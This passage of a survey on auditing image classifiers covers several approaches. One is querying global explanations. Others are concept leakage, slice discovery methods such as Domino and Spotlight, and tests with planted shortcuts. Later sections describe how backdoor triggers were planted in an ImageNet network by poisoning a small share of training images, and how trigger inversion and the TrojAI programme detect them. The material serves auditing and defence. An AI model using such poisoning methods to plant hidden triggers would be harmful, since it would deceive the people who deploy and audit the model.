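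In one example, a user asks which objects appear with sculptures in living rooms. The answer is walls in 80% of cases and sofas in 60%, based on 15 photographs. The database holds objects that were sufficient for a classifier's decision, but a user could easily mistake the answer for a fact about living rooms.

Vasu and Mangannavar trained Gemma on 50,000 artificial questions generated from 24 templates, then ran its queries and compared the results with the correct ones.

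| Test questions | Number | Correct results |
|---|---|---|
| New questions from the same templates | 500 | 95.2% |
| The same kinds of question about another dataset, Pascal VOC | 500 | 89.6% |
| Familiar questions in unfamiliar wording | 182 | 45.1% |
| Questions that need unfamiliar kinds of query | 118 | 19.5% |

A program that matched fixed text patterns scored 74.4% on the first test, and Gemma without the extra training scored 0.2%. Trained versions with 2 and 27 billion parameters did about as well on that test as the 9-billion one. Even on that test, the trained Gemma correctly answered only 49% of the questions about combinations of several objects, the questions that matter most for formulas built from such combinations. Spelling mistakes lowered its score to 79.6%, and missing words lowered it to 42.6%.

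In the last two rows of the table combined, 35.0% of the queries were correct, but 99.3% ran without an error. Vasu and Mangannavar describe this as graceful degradation, because the model falls back on the closest query it has learned. For an auditor, this is worse than an error message, since a wrong answer looks just like a right one. It would help to show the user a plain restatement of the query the program actually ran.

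The tests measure translation into SQL, but a correct query still returns a false description of the classifier if the stored explanations are wrong. Vasu and Mangannavar conclude that GLARE makes global explanations more usable, but they report no test with users.

### Faults outside the vocabulary

A rule can't describe a fault that the vocabulary of concepts has no word for. Hinns and Martens's list of region names has the same limit.

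Ghosh and colleagues measure whether a vocabulary is sufficient with a completeness score. They train a small network to reconstruct an image's embedding from its concept scores, pass the reconstruction through the rest of the target model, and compute

$$\eta = \frac{\text{accuracy from concepts} - \text{accuracy of random guessing}}{\text{accuracy of the target model} - \text{accuracy of random guessing}}.$$

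For the ViT bird classifier, the ten most important concepts scored 0.9 with several experts and 0.75 with a single rule-based model. Random guessing among 200 species is right 0.5% of the time and the target model is right 92% of the time, so a score of 0.9 corresponds to an accuracy of about 83%.

This test can miss the faults that matter most, because it counts correct labels. If a watermark makes the target model mislabel 2% of photographs and no concept represents watermarks, the concepts might give the right labels for those photographs, which would raise the score. A better way to find weaknesses is to list the photographs on which the concept-based model and the target model disagree, especially the target's known errors, and look for a property they share. The ViT on ADE20K kept 31% of its original score on average after Vasu and colleagues removed every object in the minimal sets,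 so the photographs with the highest remaining scores would also be worth checking.

Once someone suspects that a classifier uses a new concept, TCAV can test this with a few dozen pictures. A sparse autoencoder may also find a feature for the watermark without anyone suspecting it first, but a person still has to recognise what the feature represents.

### Hidden information in predicted concepts

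A concept is either present or absent, but its predicted value is usually a number with many decimal places, and the extra detail can identify the class. Researchers call this leakage. Suppose two bird species both have red bellies, but the concept predictor gives 0.91 for one and 0.99 for the other because the embedding also contains the shape of the beak. An expert can then separate the species perfectly with a threshold of 0.95. Its rule includes only red bellies, even though the difference in values comes from the beak.

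A direct test for leakage is to round every predicted concept to 0 or 1, retrain the expert and see how much its accuracy or fidelity falls. Ghosh and colleagues compare their method with models that Havasi and colleagues designed in 2022 to prevent leakage by using only rounded values. The best of these models reached 0.81 on birds, 0.84 on animals and 0.73 on effusion, while the experts and residual reached 0.84, 0.86 and 0.86. The gaps are consistent with some leakage, but the models also differ in other ways, so only rounding the experts' own concepts would show how much the experts depend on leakage.

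Another test replaces the predicted concept values with the true ones, which contain no hidden detail, so an expert that relies on leakage should become less accurate. When Ghosh and colleagues corrected 20 concepts on the harder bird photographs, the accuracy of the ViT-based experts rose from 91% to 96%. This suggests that the experts use the concepts at least partly as labelled. But if nearly all birds of a species have the same labels, the true values also help to identify the species, so accuracy might rise even if the experts rely partly on leakage.

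### Concepts with the wrong name

A vector or feature may also represent something other than what its name suggests. Suppose one activation $a_1$ measures stripes, another activation $a_2$ measures grass, and a class's logit is $5a_2$, so stripes don't affect it. If most of the example pictures for "striped" show zebras on grass, the concept vector might be $(0.6, 0.8)$. The sensitivity is then $0.6 \times 0 + 0.8 \times 5 = 4$ for every image, so "striped" gets the highest possible TCAV score.

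The significance test doesn't detect this, because it changes the random pictures but keeps the concept pictures, so all 500 runs include the grass. Comparing striped animals on grass with plain animals on grass would give a vector close to $(1, 0)$ and a sensitivity of 0. Kim and colleagues' relative TCAV makes this kind of comparison by replacing the random pictures with examples of a related concept. They also suggest sorting other images by their similarity to a vector. When they sorted pictures of stripes with a vector for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes, so the vector probably represents business clothes at least in part.

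Labelled datasets have the same problem. In Ghosh and colleagues' results for AwA2, one expert used the concept "smelly" to classify some horses. A photograph can't show a smell, so the concept predictor must have learned something visible that the animals labelled "smelly" have in common. The rule may therefore mislead readers even if it is faithful to the expert.

Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that their concepts may not reflect causal effects. The strongest test of a visible concept is to change only that concept in the photographs. For "forest", an analyst could put each bird in front of a forest and then a lake, and count how often the target model's label changes. An analyst can't edit "smelly" in a photograph this way, and would first have to find out what the predictor responds to and rename the concept.

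## Grouping a classifier's errors with a mixture model

A surrogate can match a classifier closely and still miss its mistakes, so slice discovery looks for the mistakes directly. Given a trained classifier and a set of labelled images, it searches for groups of similar images that the classifier often gets wrong.

### The error gap of a slice

*Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) defines a slice's performance gap as the classifier's accuracy on the whole dataset minus its accuracy on the slice. For example, if a classifier labels 1,000 photographs of cats and dogs, and 50 of them show cats at night, the performance gap for that slice is the classifier's accuracy on all 1,000 photographs minus its accuracy on those 50.

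| Group | Photographs | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats at night | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| Everything else | 950 | 930 | 97.9% |
| All | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |

The gap is 55 percentage points. Cats at night make up 5% of the photographs and 60% of the errors, yet the problem doesn't show in the overall accuracy. With 50 photographs, the margin of error on the 40% accuracy is about 14 points either way, so the gap is very unlikely to be chance. With five photographs, the margin would be about 43 points.

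A developer could find this gap by counting if someone had recorded which photographs were taken at night. Slice discovery is for collections without such records. A useful slice has a high error rate, and its images share a property that a person can name, which researchers call coherence. Without coherence, the 50 misclassified photographs would count as a useful slice because their accuracy is 0%, but the developer would learn nothing new from them.

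### How Domino finds and names slices

*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) presents a three-step method of the same name that uses a mixture model to look for slices that are coherent and full of errors.

1. **Embed.** Turn each image into a vector $z_i$ with CLIP, a network trained on 400 million pairs of images and text. CLIP also turns phrases into vectors, and places a phrase close to the images it describes.
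2. **Slice.** Fit a mixture model to the vectors $z_i$, the true labels $y_i$ and the classifier's predictions $\hat{y}_i$ together.
3. **Describe.** For each slice, find the phrase whose vector best matches what sets the slice apart from the rest of its class.

The second step maximises

$$\sum_i \log \sum_j \pi_j\, N(z_i \mid \boldsymbol{\mu}_j, \boldsymbol{\Sigma}_j)\; p_j(y_i)^{\gamma}\; \hat{p}_j(\hat{y}_i)^{\gamma}.$$

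Component $j$ has a weight $\pi_j$, a normal density over the image vectors, and probabilities $p_j$ for each true label and $\hat{p}_j$ for each predicted label. It is therefore a cluster of images with similar content, labels and predictions, whereas a component in a mixture of regressions is a linear model.

The exponent $\gamma$ sets how much weight the labels and predictions get relative to the image's content. Suppose the classifier calls a cat a dog, and two clusters of equal weight both contain only cats. The classifier predicts "dog" for 10% of the images in cluster A and 80% of those in cluster B, but the image's vector is 100 times as likely under A as under B. With $\gamma = 0$, the odds are 100 to 1 that the image belongs to A. With $\gamma = 1$, they are still 12.5 to 1 for A. With $\gamma = 10$, the value Eyuboglu and colleagues used, they are about 10 million to 1 for B. A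 large $\gamma$ therefore groups errors of the same kind into one cluster, even if the images have less in common. Eyuboglu and colleagues advise lowering $\gamma$ when the slices look incoherent and raising it when the classifier does well on them.

Domino fits 25 clusters and keeps those with the largest values of $\sum_c |\hat{p}_j(c) - p_j(c)|$, where $c$ runs over the classes. Cluster B scores $|0.8 - 0| + |0.2 - 1| = 1.6$, while a cluster without errors scores 0. A cluster with equal numbers of cats classified as dogs and dogs classified as cats would also score 0, although every prediction in it is wrong. Domino makes such clusters unlikely by starting each cluster from a single combination of true and predicted label.

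To describe a slice, Domino averages the slice's image vectors and subtracts the average vector of its most common class. Suppose the vectors have only two entries, one for "cat" and one for "night". If the slice's average is (0.9, 0.6), the phrase "a photo of a cat", at (1, 0), scores 0.9 and "a photo at night", at (0, 1), scores 0.6. Subtracting a class average of (0.9, 0.1) leaves (0, 0.5), so the cat phrase now scores 0 and the night phrase 0.5. The subtraction removes what cat images have in common, so the description mentions night instead.

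### Domino on planted slices

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 combinations of a dataset, a model and a slice on which they had made the model do badly. The data were photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. They planted three kinds of slice: a rare subgroup, a subgroup with many wrong training labels, and images that break a correlation in the training data, such as X-rays of collapsed lungs without the chest tube that usually accompanies them. Some of the models were trained networks, and others were simulated predictions in which they scattered the remaining errors at random, so the planted slice was probably the only one to find.

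Domino found 36% of the planted slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For the rare and mislabelled slices in photographs, an average of 6.4 of the top ten images in Domino's best-matching slice belonged to the planted slice, about twice as many as for the next-best method. Domino ranked the planted slice's name, or a synonym, first among thousands of phrases in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the kind of slice.

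On the slices that break a correlation, simply sorting the images by true and predicted label did better than Domino's mixture model. This makes sense, because a classifier that relies on chest tubes will miss collapsed lungs without tubes and raise false alarms for healthy lungs with them, so its false negatives and false positives are already close to the planted slice. A developer who suspects a shortcut should therefore look at these two groups before trying a more complex method.

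With trained networks, the CLIP embedding did no better than BiT, which is learned from images alone, but both scored nearly 15 percentage points higher than the classifier's internal activations. The activations came much closer on slices where a correlation fails to hold, probably because a classifier that relies on chest tubes has to represent them.

All of these scores use the discovered slice that best matches the planted one. A developer wouldn't know in advance which slice to look at and would have to examine every slice Domino returns.

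### Spotlight and PlaneSpot

d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, search for one region at a time. Each image has a vector $x_i$ from the classifier's last hidden layer and a loss $\ell_i$, which is high when the classifier gives the true label a low probability. Spotlight gives the image a weight $k_i = \max(1 - \tau\|x_i - \boldsymbol{\mu}\|^2, 0)$, then moves the centre $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ and adjusts the width through $\tau$ to maximise the weighted average loss, subject to $\sum_i k_i \ge S$. Without the minimum size $S$, the region could shrink to the single worst image. For photographs, $S$ is 2% of the dataset. To find another region, Spotlight reduces the losses of the images it has already covered and searches again.

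For a classifier that predicted perceived gender from faces, the first five regions Spotlight found contained mainly profile views, young children, shadowed or obscured faces, Black faces in poor light, and Asian faces. Spotlight had no access to labels for age, race or pose. Sorting the images by loss alone produced an unstructured mix of problems. The chest X-ray result was less convincing because the researchers could spot the same faults just by looking at the images with the highest losses.

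Unlike Domino, Spotlight can't tell false positives from false negatives, since both have high losses. It also depends on what the classifier represents. d'Eon and colleagues warn that a classifier that uses backgrounds to tell land birds from water birds may represent little else, in which case a region in its last layer couldn't isolate one kind of bird. Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, later tested an ordinary network on these pictures. On average, 5% of the top images in Spotlight's best-matching slices came from the known problem groups, compared with 53% for Domino. Spotlight also did poorly on their three other datasets, so the classifier's use of backgrounds can't fully explain the poor results.

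*Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) introduces PlaneSpot, which also uses the classifier's own representation but first compresses it to two dimensions. PlaneSpot adds the classifier's confidence in the true class as a third coordinate and fits a mixture of Gaussians to the three coordinates. It then ranks the clusters by error rate multiplied by number of errors. A cluster with 30 errors in 50 images scores 18, and one with 40 errors in 400 scores 4, so PlaneSpot lists the smaller cluster first.

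To compare methods, Plumb and colleagues generated pictures of coloured shapes and trained networks to detect squares. For each network, they mislabelled the training pictures in one to three subgroups, creating "blindspots" whose exact contents they knew. A method found a blindspot if its slices covered at least 80% of the blindspot, counting only slices with at least 80% of their images in that blindspot. They then created blindspots in networks trained on photographs from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes, and lowered both thresholds to 50%. The fourth method in the table, Barlow, fits a decision tree to features from a separate network.

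| Method | Blindspots found, shapes | False discoveries, shapes | Blindspots found, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 2% | 48% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 9% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 7% | 38% |
| Barlow | 43% | 3% | 9% |

Every method did much worse on photographs, despite the easier thresholds. There is no false-discovery rate for photographs because a slice that matches no planted blindspot may reveal one that arose naturally. The methods also found a smaller share of the blindspots when a network had several, often because they merged two into one slice. On photographs, all four methods had more trouble with narrow blindspots, such as elephants with people, than with broad ones, such as zebras.

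Each method's settings also had a large effect. Plumb and colleagues tuned them on 20 extra networks with known blindspots, which a developer with a single real classifier can't do.

### What people conclude from a slice

A slice is a set of images, and someone has to work out what the images have in common. Johnson and colleagues tested whether people do this correctly. They trained a network to detect objects in COCO photographs, planted no faults, and ran Domino and PlaneSpot on its results for aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. As a baseline, they used random sets of misclassified images.

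Fifteen computer-science students each looked at 12 slices of 20 images and, for each slice, described a group of images on which they thought the network did badly. Three students saw each slice, and together the students produced 180 hypotheses. To check a hypothesis, the researchers collected up to 40 photographs that fitted the description, whether or not the network had classified them correctly. They counted the hypothesis as correct if the network's accuracy on these photographs was at least 20 percentage points lower than its accuracy on the object in general. They found enough photographs to check 136 of the hypotheses.

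| Source of the images | Correct hypotheses |
|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Domino | 73% |

Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. This is good evidence that Domino can help people, though more than a quarter of the hypotheses people formed using it were wrong. PlaneSpot had found more of the planted blindspots in COCO photographs than Domino, so a method that is better at finding planted faults isn't necessarily more useful for natural ones.

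Coherent slices were no more reliable than the rest. When at least 15 of the 20 images fitted a student's description, the hypothesis was correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all Domino and PlaneSpot slices. Plumb and colleagues illustrate how this can happen with a classifier that is right on 90% of photographs of zebras with people. A method that looks for errors might return a slice containing only photographs from the other 10%. The slice would be perfectly coherent, but a user would wrongly conclude that the classifier always fails on zebras with people.

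The students also disagreed about what they saw. All three gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the Domino and PlaneSpot slices, such as one of broccoli on pizza, and all three descriptions differed for 30%. Johnson and colleagues suggest tools that let users test a hypothesis immediately and that search for counterexamples. For the zebras, such a search would retrieve the photographs the classifier got right.

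### Adding reports and metadata to chest X-rays

Hospital images usually come with text that could help to identify a slice. In *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation*, Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026) extended Domino to use this text. They embedded each chest X-ray, its radiology report and its metadata with BioMedCLIP, a CLIP-style model for medical data, and joined the vectors before fitting Domino's mixture model.

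They planted three faults, each in a different classifier.

- **Correlation:** in the training data for collapsed lungs, medical devices appeared mostly in X-rays without the condition.
- **Rare view:** only 2% of the training X-rays with an enlarged heart were taken from the side.
- **Wrong labels:** 30% of the frontal X-rays with an abnormality had the wrong training label.

For each fault, they repeated the experiment 100 times with 1,000 training and 300 test images. The planted group always made up 20% of the test images. The table shows, on average, what share of a slice's top ten images belonged to the planted group. The second-last row gives the planted group's share of all misclassified images.

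| Information used | Correlation | Rare view | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Image and metadata | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Image, report and metadata | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Report and metadata | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Metadata | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.36 |
| All errors, without slicing | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| Best of five random groups of ten errors | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.84 |

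The last row is calculated from the row above it, not measured in the experiment. It matters because Liu and colleagues allowed up to five slices per run and reported the one with the highest score. For the correlation fault, keeping the best of five random groups of ten errors would raise the score from 0.47 to about 0.65. By this stricter standard, only the rare-view results are clearly better than chance. The metadata also include the view, so counting errors by view would probably have found that fault too.

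The method's words for the slices are more encouraging. It looks for words that appear more often in the text for a slice's errors than in the text for correctly classified images of the same class. It returned "tube" and "line" for the medical devices and "lateral" for the side view. For the frontal X-rays with wrong labels, it returned "portable", because portable machines take frontal images. That word might lead a reader to attribute the errors to portable machines instead of wrong labels.

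Wrong labels were the hardest fault to find, and with metadata alone, more than half the runs produced no valid slice. Liu and colleagues explain that label noise increased errors on both healthy and abnormal X-rays. The healthy X-rays outnumbered the planted group, so the mixture model formed unstable clusters around the few abnormal images. Raising the planted group's share of the test set from 20% to 30% improved results for every kind of embedding.

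### Dog breeds and military vehicles

CLIP-like models learn from images on the web, where dogs are much more common than armoured vehicles. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Alblas, Liezenga et al., 2026) examines whether slice discovery works equally well for both. The method subtracts the average vector of an image's class from the image's own vector, so that the remainder should describe the surroundings, and then clusters the remainders. A language model, GPT-5 mini, describes what ten images from each cluster share in up to five terms. The clustering does not use the classifier's predictions, so it groups images only by similarity, and the researchers measure accuracy in each cluster afterwards.

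On 887 test photographs of dogs, a breed classifier was 90% accurate. The method found nine clusters, including puppies, dogs in snow and dogs on furniture, but 53% of the photographs were not in any cluster. The worst cluster had 71% accuracy, and its description included cluttered backgrounds and blur. It contained only 14 photographs, so it had about four errors. A random group of 14 would have at least that many about 4% of the time, and the chance of seeing such a group is higher among nine clusters, so this is weak evidence that the classifier does worse on such photographs.

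The researchers then damaged every test photograph with one of five effects, and accuracy fell to 38%. The method sorted all the photographs into three clusters. One contained those with artificial rain or snow, one contained most of those with black bars, and one contained those with motion blur or a large blacked-out strip. Mild and severe versions of an effect ended up in the same cluster. The method therefore recovered the planted faults fairly well, though it merged some. The test was also easier than a real search because there were no undamaged photographs to separate from the damaged ones.

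The researchers used 289 images of military vehicles cropped from three videos from Ukraine. The clusters mostly matched the videos. One cluster, with 44% accuracy, consisted almost entirely of images from the second video, which had poor picture quality. This was a real weakness, but calculating accuracy for each video would also have revealed it. The description was "silhouette, color, angle, background, lighting", which omits the poor picture quality. When they added two more collections, for a total of 2,197 images, most of the 22 clusters contained images from only one collection.

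Alblas and colleagues offer two explanations for the difference. Military vehicles are rare in the embedding model's training data, so it may represent them poorly. The vehicles' surroundings also vary little, which undermines the subtraction step. If every picture of a certain tank shows snow, the average vector for that tank includes snow, and subtracting it removes the snow as well as the tank. Their measurements fit this account. The dog vectors grouped strongly by breed before the subtraction and not at all afterwards, while the subtraction hardly changed how the vectors from the Ukrainian videos grouped by vehicle type. The researchers say their experiments can't separate the two causes.

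Two design differences make the comparison less clear. They damaged only the dog photographs, so nobody knows whether the method would have recovered the same faults in vehicle photographs. They also used the same CLIP-like model to classify and embed the vehicles, whereas the dog classifier was separate from the embedding model. If the shared model can't distinguish two vehicles, it will misclassify them and give the clustering step poor information.

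### What slices leave out

Slice discovery can find only errors that occur on the labelled images, so it will miss a planted trigger that appears in none of those images. d'Eon and colleagues point out that Spotlight can reveal a systematic error but can't prove that there are none. Like Eyuboglu and colleagues, they warn that such tools could give developers a false sense of security.

The labels can also be wrong. When d'Eon and colleagues examined a classifier of Amazon reviews, nearly all of the reviews with the highest losses had star ratings that contradicted the text. Spotlight looks for regions of similar reviews, so it mostly avoided these scattered mistakes and found reviews in Spanish, which the classifier always predicted to be negative. Searching for similar inputs doesn't help when the labelling mistakes are consistent. If annotators labelled 40 out of 50 foxes as dogs and the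 classifier classified all 50 as foxes, the foxes would form a coherent slice with a measured accuracy of 20%, even though every prediction was correct. Someone has to check the labels in a slice before trying to repair the classifier.

Even a correct slice doesn't explain why the classifier makes the errors in it. Konforti and colleagues object that descriptions from an outside language model are disconnected from how the classifier reaches its answers. Their method, CB-SLICE, works on concept bottleneck models, which predict named concepts and then predict the label from those concepts alone. It changes one concept at a time to find which affect the label most, groups the misclassified images by their scores for those concepts, and reports the concepts that define each group.

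In one slice, the model mistook land birds for water birds in pictures with lakes in the background. CB-SLICE showed that the model had also wrongly predicted "medium size" for these birds, and about 94% of the medium-sized birds in the dataset are water birds. A description based only on the pictures would probably attribute the errors to the water, even though the model classified about 80% of land birds on water correctly. In another slice, of men with blond hair, the model predicted the concepts correctly but still got the label wrong, because the training data contained few such men. Fixing the first fault requires better recognition of size, while fixing the second requires more pictures of blond men.

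This kind of explanation requires concept labels and a model designed to use them. A developer with an ordinary classifier would also have to train a concept bottleneck model, and that model's errors may have different causes from the original classifier's.

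## Testing whether explanations find known faults

Nobody has a complete list of an ordinary classifier's faults, so it's hard to tell how many an explanation has missed. Researchers can instead put a fault into a model and test whether someone who doesn't know about it can find it from the explanation. Eyuboglu and colleagues used planted slices to test Domino on a similar principle.

### What the test has to control

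A careful version of the test has four steps.

1. Train one model on data that contain a fault, such as X-rays in which every young child's image has a hospital tag. Train another on the same data without the fault.
2. Add the tag to other images and count how many labels change, to confirm that only the faulty model relies on it.
3. Show people explanations of one of the models, without telling them which it is or what to look for.
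4. Count how often they report the fault for each model.

The clean model is necessary because an explanation can highlight a tag that the model ignores. Suppose investigators examine 100 models, 20 of them faulty, and the explanations lead them to flag 16 of the faulty models and 24 of the 80 clean ones. They have found 80% of the faulty models, but only 16 of the 40 models they flagged are faulty. If they had tested only faulty models, they would have measured the 80% but not the false alarms.

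Confirming a suspected shortcut, as in the watermark and Waterbirds experiments, is easier than discovering an unknown one. An investigator who suspects that a classifier relies on a hospital tag can look at one corner of a heat map or test a single concept. Without that suspicion, the investigator has to notice the tag among everything else in the explanation.

### Planted shortcuts in X-rays and dog photographs

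Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues ran a test with most of these controls in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays and recognise ten breeds of dog. They planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in the training images of a single class.

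To check that a network had learned the signal, the researchers took images that it had not assigned to the class linked to the signal, added the signal, and measured the share that it then assigned to that class. A network counted as faulty if this share was above 85%. For clean networks, the share had to stay below 10% for every class and all three signals.

The researchers tested four kinds of heat map, TCAV, and influence functions. Influence functions rank the training images by their effect on the model's loss for a given test image. The researchers compared heat maps using SSIM, a measure of visual similarity that gives identical images a score of 1. The table shows how closely the heat maps for tagged images resembled an ideal map that highlights only the tag.

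| Method | Hands, faulty model | Hands, clean model | Dogs, faulty model | Dogs, clean model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies) | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The clean models' maps often highlight the tag nearly as much as the faulty models' maps do, so a highlighted tag is weak evidence that the model uses it. For dogs, plain gradients matched the ideal map better on the clean model than on the faulty one. Blur was harder to detect even when the researchers knew where it was, with scores between 0.13 and 0.21 for the faulty models of hands.

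To simulate a search for an unknown signal, Adebayo and colleagues compared the two models' maps on images without it. If the maps look alike, a user can't detect the signal from them. For the tag, guided backpropagation gave similarities of 0.64 to 0.75, while the other methods gave 0.32 to 0.42, which is mostly weak similarity by the researchers' rule of thumb. They conclude that none of the methods reliably reveals an unknown signal. That may well be right, since a user who has only the faulty model can't make this comparison, and a difference between two maps doesn't show what is wrong. But their tables don't include the similarity between two clean models' maps, so it's unclear how much of the difference comes from the fault.

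TCAV did better on known signals. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested those concepts, but it missed the blur. It didn't raise false alarms on the clean models. When the researchers tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, the scores for faulty and clean models didn't differ significantly. An analyst who doesn't think to test "hospital tag" would probably not learn about it from the other concepts.

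ACE, an extension of TCAV, proposes concepts automatically by cutting images into segments, so in principle it could find a tag that nobody suspects. But its segmentation algorithms isolated the tag in only 25% of the images tested, and they didn't work for stripes or blur.

### What 200 users concluded

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people to judge dog-breed classifiers, and told only some of the participants about possible misleading signals. They all rated how likely they were to recommend a model for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings.

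| Explanation | Clean model, not told | Clean model, told | Faulty model, not told | Faulty model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None (predictions only) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only people who had both a warning and TCAV clearly rejected the faulty model. But even without a warning, people gave it a median rating of 4 when they saw only predictions and 3 when they also saw any of the explanations. The researchers mark these results as statistically significant. With SmoothGrad or TCAV, people still gave the clean model a 4, so the faulty model's lower rating wasn't just general distrust. With influence functions, both models got a 3, so general distrust might explain the lower rating.

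The study therefore gives good evidence that these explanations don't lead unwarned users to reject a faulty model, but weaker evidence that they give such users no information. About a quarter of the participants had no familiarity with machine learning, and specialists might do better. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may be effective at detecting unknown shortcuts, and proposes a way to compare types of explanation on this task.

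### How far the result applies to global explanations

TCAV is the only main method in the study that describes a whole class. The study didn't test surrogates, mixtures of regressions, extracted rules or clusters of heat maps, so it can't show that these would fail.

Adebayo and colleagues also assumed that a user who doesn't know about the signal sees only images without it. This condition is harsher than the one many global methods face, because a summary of the training data would include images with the signal, just as the heat-map clusters for Lapuschkin and colleagues' horse classifier included the tagged images. The condition is realistic when an attacker has planted a trigger and kept it out of the data the auditor receives.

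The false alarms are a more general problem, because clustering heat maps doesn't remove an error that the maps share. Anyone who tests a global method should therefore also run it on clean models and count the faults it reports there. Liu and Yang partly addressed this in their 2026 audit of stroke models by checking the other problems that Astra listed as well as the planted flaws.

### Planted triggers in an ImageNet classifier

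A trigger is a stricter test of discovery because it can be absent from every image the investigator has. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 triggers in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.

- **Patches:** four small pictures, such as a smiley face that makes the network answer "bullfrog". These worked on 92% to 98% of test images.
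- **Styles:** four textures applied to the whole image, such as jaguar spots. These worked 82% to 100% of the time.
- **Natural objects:** a fork, an apple, a sandwich and a doughnut. The researchers relabelled training photographs that already contained these objects, so that a fork, for instance, led to "cicada". These worked 31% to 43% of the time.

Half of the patches and styles worked only on images of a single class. Planting each trigger required altering or relabelling about one image in 3,000 (one in 1,500 for the natural objects). Together, the triggers lowered the network's accuracy on clean images by 2.9 percentage points.

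Casper and colleagues first tested 16 local explanation methods, including LIME and versions of SHAP, on an easy task. They applied each method to images that already contained a patch and measured how well its heat map matched the patch's location. Most methods struggled to beat a simple edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all. Only occlusion, which covers parts of the image and records how the output changes, beat it consistently. A heat map that resembles a plausible object may therefore reflect the edges in the picture more than the classifier's behaviour.

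They then tested nine feature-synthesis methods, which need no image of the trigger. The simplest starts from random pixels and repeatedly adjusts them to raise the score for one class. Others optimise a patch that raises the score when pasted onto many photographs. The best ones optimise an image generator instead of individual pixels, so the patches look more like real objects. These methods come closer to global explanations than heat maps do, because they search for what raises a class's score in general.

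For each method, 100 people looked at ten synthetic images per trigger and chose the trigger from eight options. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time, and the best result was 49%. No method worked for the styles. Showing people the images from all nine methods together gave the best results overall, though not by a statistically significant margin. The researchers also tried CLIP as a much cheaper substitute for people, but it did worse and was less consistent.

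These scores probably overstate how well people would do in a real audit. An investigator has no list of eight options, and every question in the survey had a correct answer, so participants had no opportunity to report a fault in a clean model. Casper and colleagues point out that networks tend to learn planted triggers very strongly, which may make them much easier to find than ordinary faults.

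### The 2024 competition

A public competition that ended in March 2024 used the same network. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports that an entry by Yun and colleagues beat the 49% record. They fine-tuned an image generator and favoured patches that confused the network with planted faults in ways they didn't confuse a clean network. Style triggers remained difficult.

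The other challenge was closer to a real search. The organisers planted four more triggers, kept them secret, and let entrants use any method to identify them. The triggers were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. According to MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*, two of the five entries found all four, two found three and one found only the spoon.

Nicolson's TextCAVs, one of the entries that found all four, produces something close to a global explanation in terms of concepts. It adapts TCAV so that users can specify a concept by name instead of supplying example pictures.

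1. Train a linear layer that converts CLIP's vectors into the target model's internal activations.
2. Ask a language model for words related to each ImageNet class, and pass CLIP's vector for each word through the linear layer to get a concept vector.
3. Measure how sensitive each class's score is to each concept, as in TCAV.
4. Do the same for an ordinary network trained on ImageNet, and subtract.
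5. List the five concepts with the largest difference for each class.

The subtraction removes concepts that a normal network also uses. The score for "drum" may well be sensitive to "drumstick" in both networks, but it should be unusually sensitive to "carrot" only in the network with the planted triggers. Because the guesses were open-ended, getting all four right is strong evidence that the method can find unknown triggers of this kind. But the entrants knew that there were four triggers and that all were natural objects, and an auditor may not have a clean network for comparison. The competition also didn't count false alarms.

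### What the TrojAI programme learned

From 2020, IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, funded the TrojAI programme to detect planted triggers. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes the results. Research teams submitted programs that estimate the probability that a model contains a trigger, and evaluators ran them on hidden sets of clean and poisoned models. Including clean models allowed the evaluators to count false alarms as well as successful detections.

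The two main approaches were weight analysis and trigger inversion. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running the model. It is fast, but it works best on small models with known examples for comparison, and its accuracy drops sharply on large ones. Trigger inversion, which is much like feature synthesis, searches for an input pattern that makes the model misbehave. It takes far more computation but was arguably the most successful approach in the programme. It is also more useful for explanation because it produces a candidate trigger that a person can examine and test, while weight analysis may produce only a warning.

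In two rounds that the evaluators analysed, combining detectors from several teams also gave better probability estimates than combining detectors from only one team. But detectors designed for images often failed on text and needed substantial changes. Reese and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet remove a trigger completely without harming the model, and that large language models remain an unsolved problem.

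### Weaknesses that nobody planted

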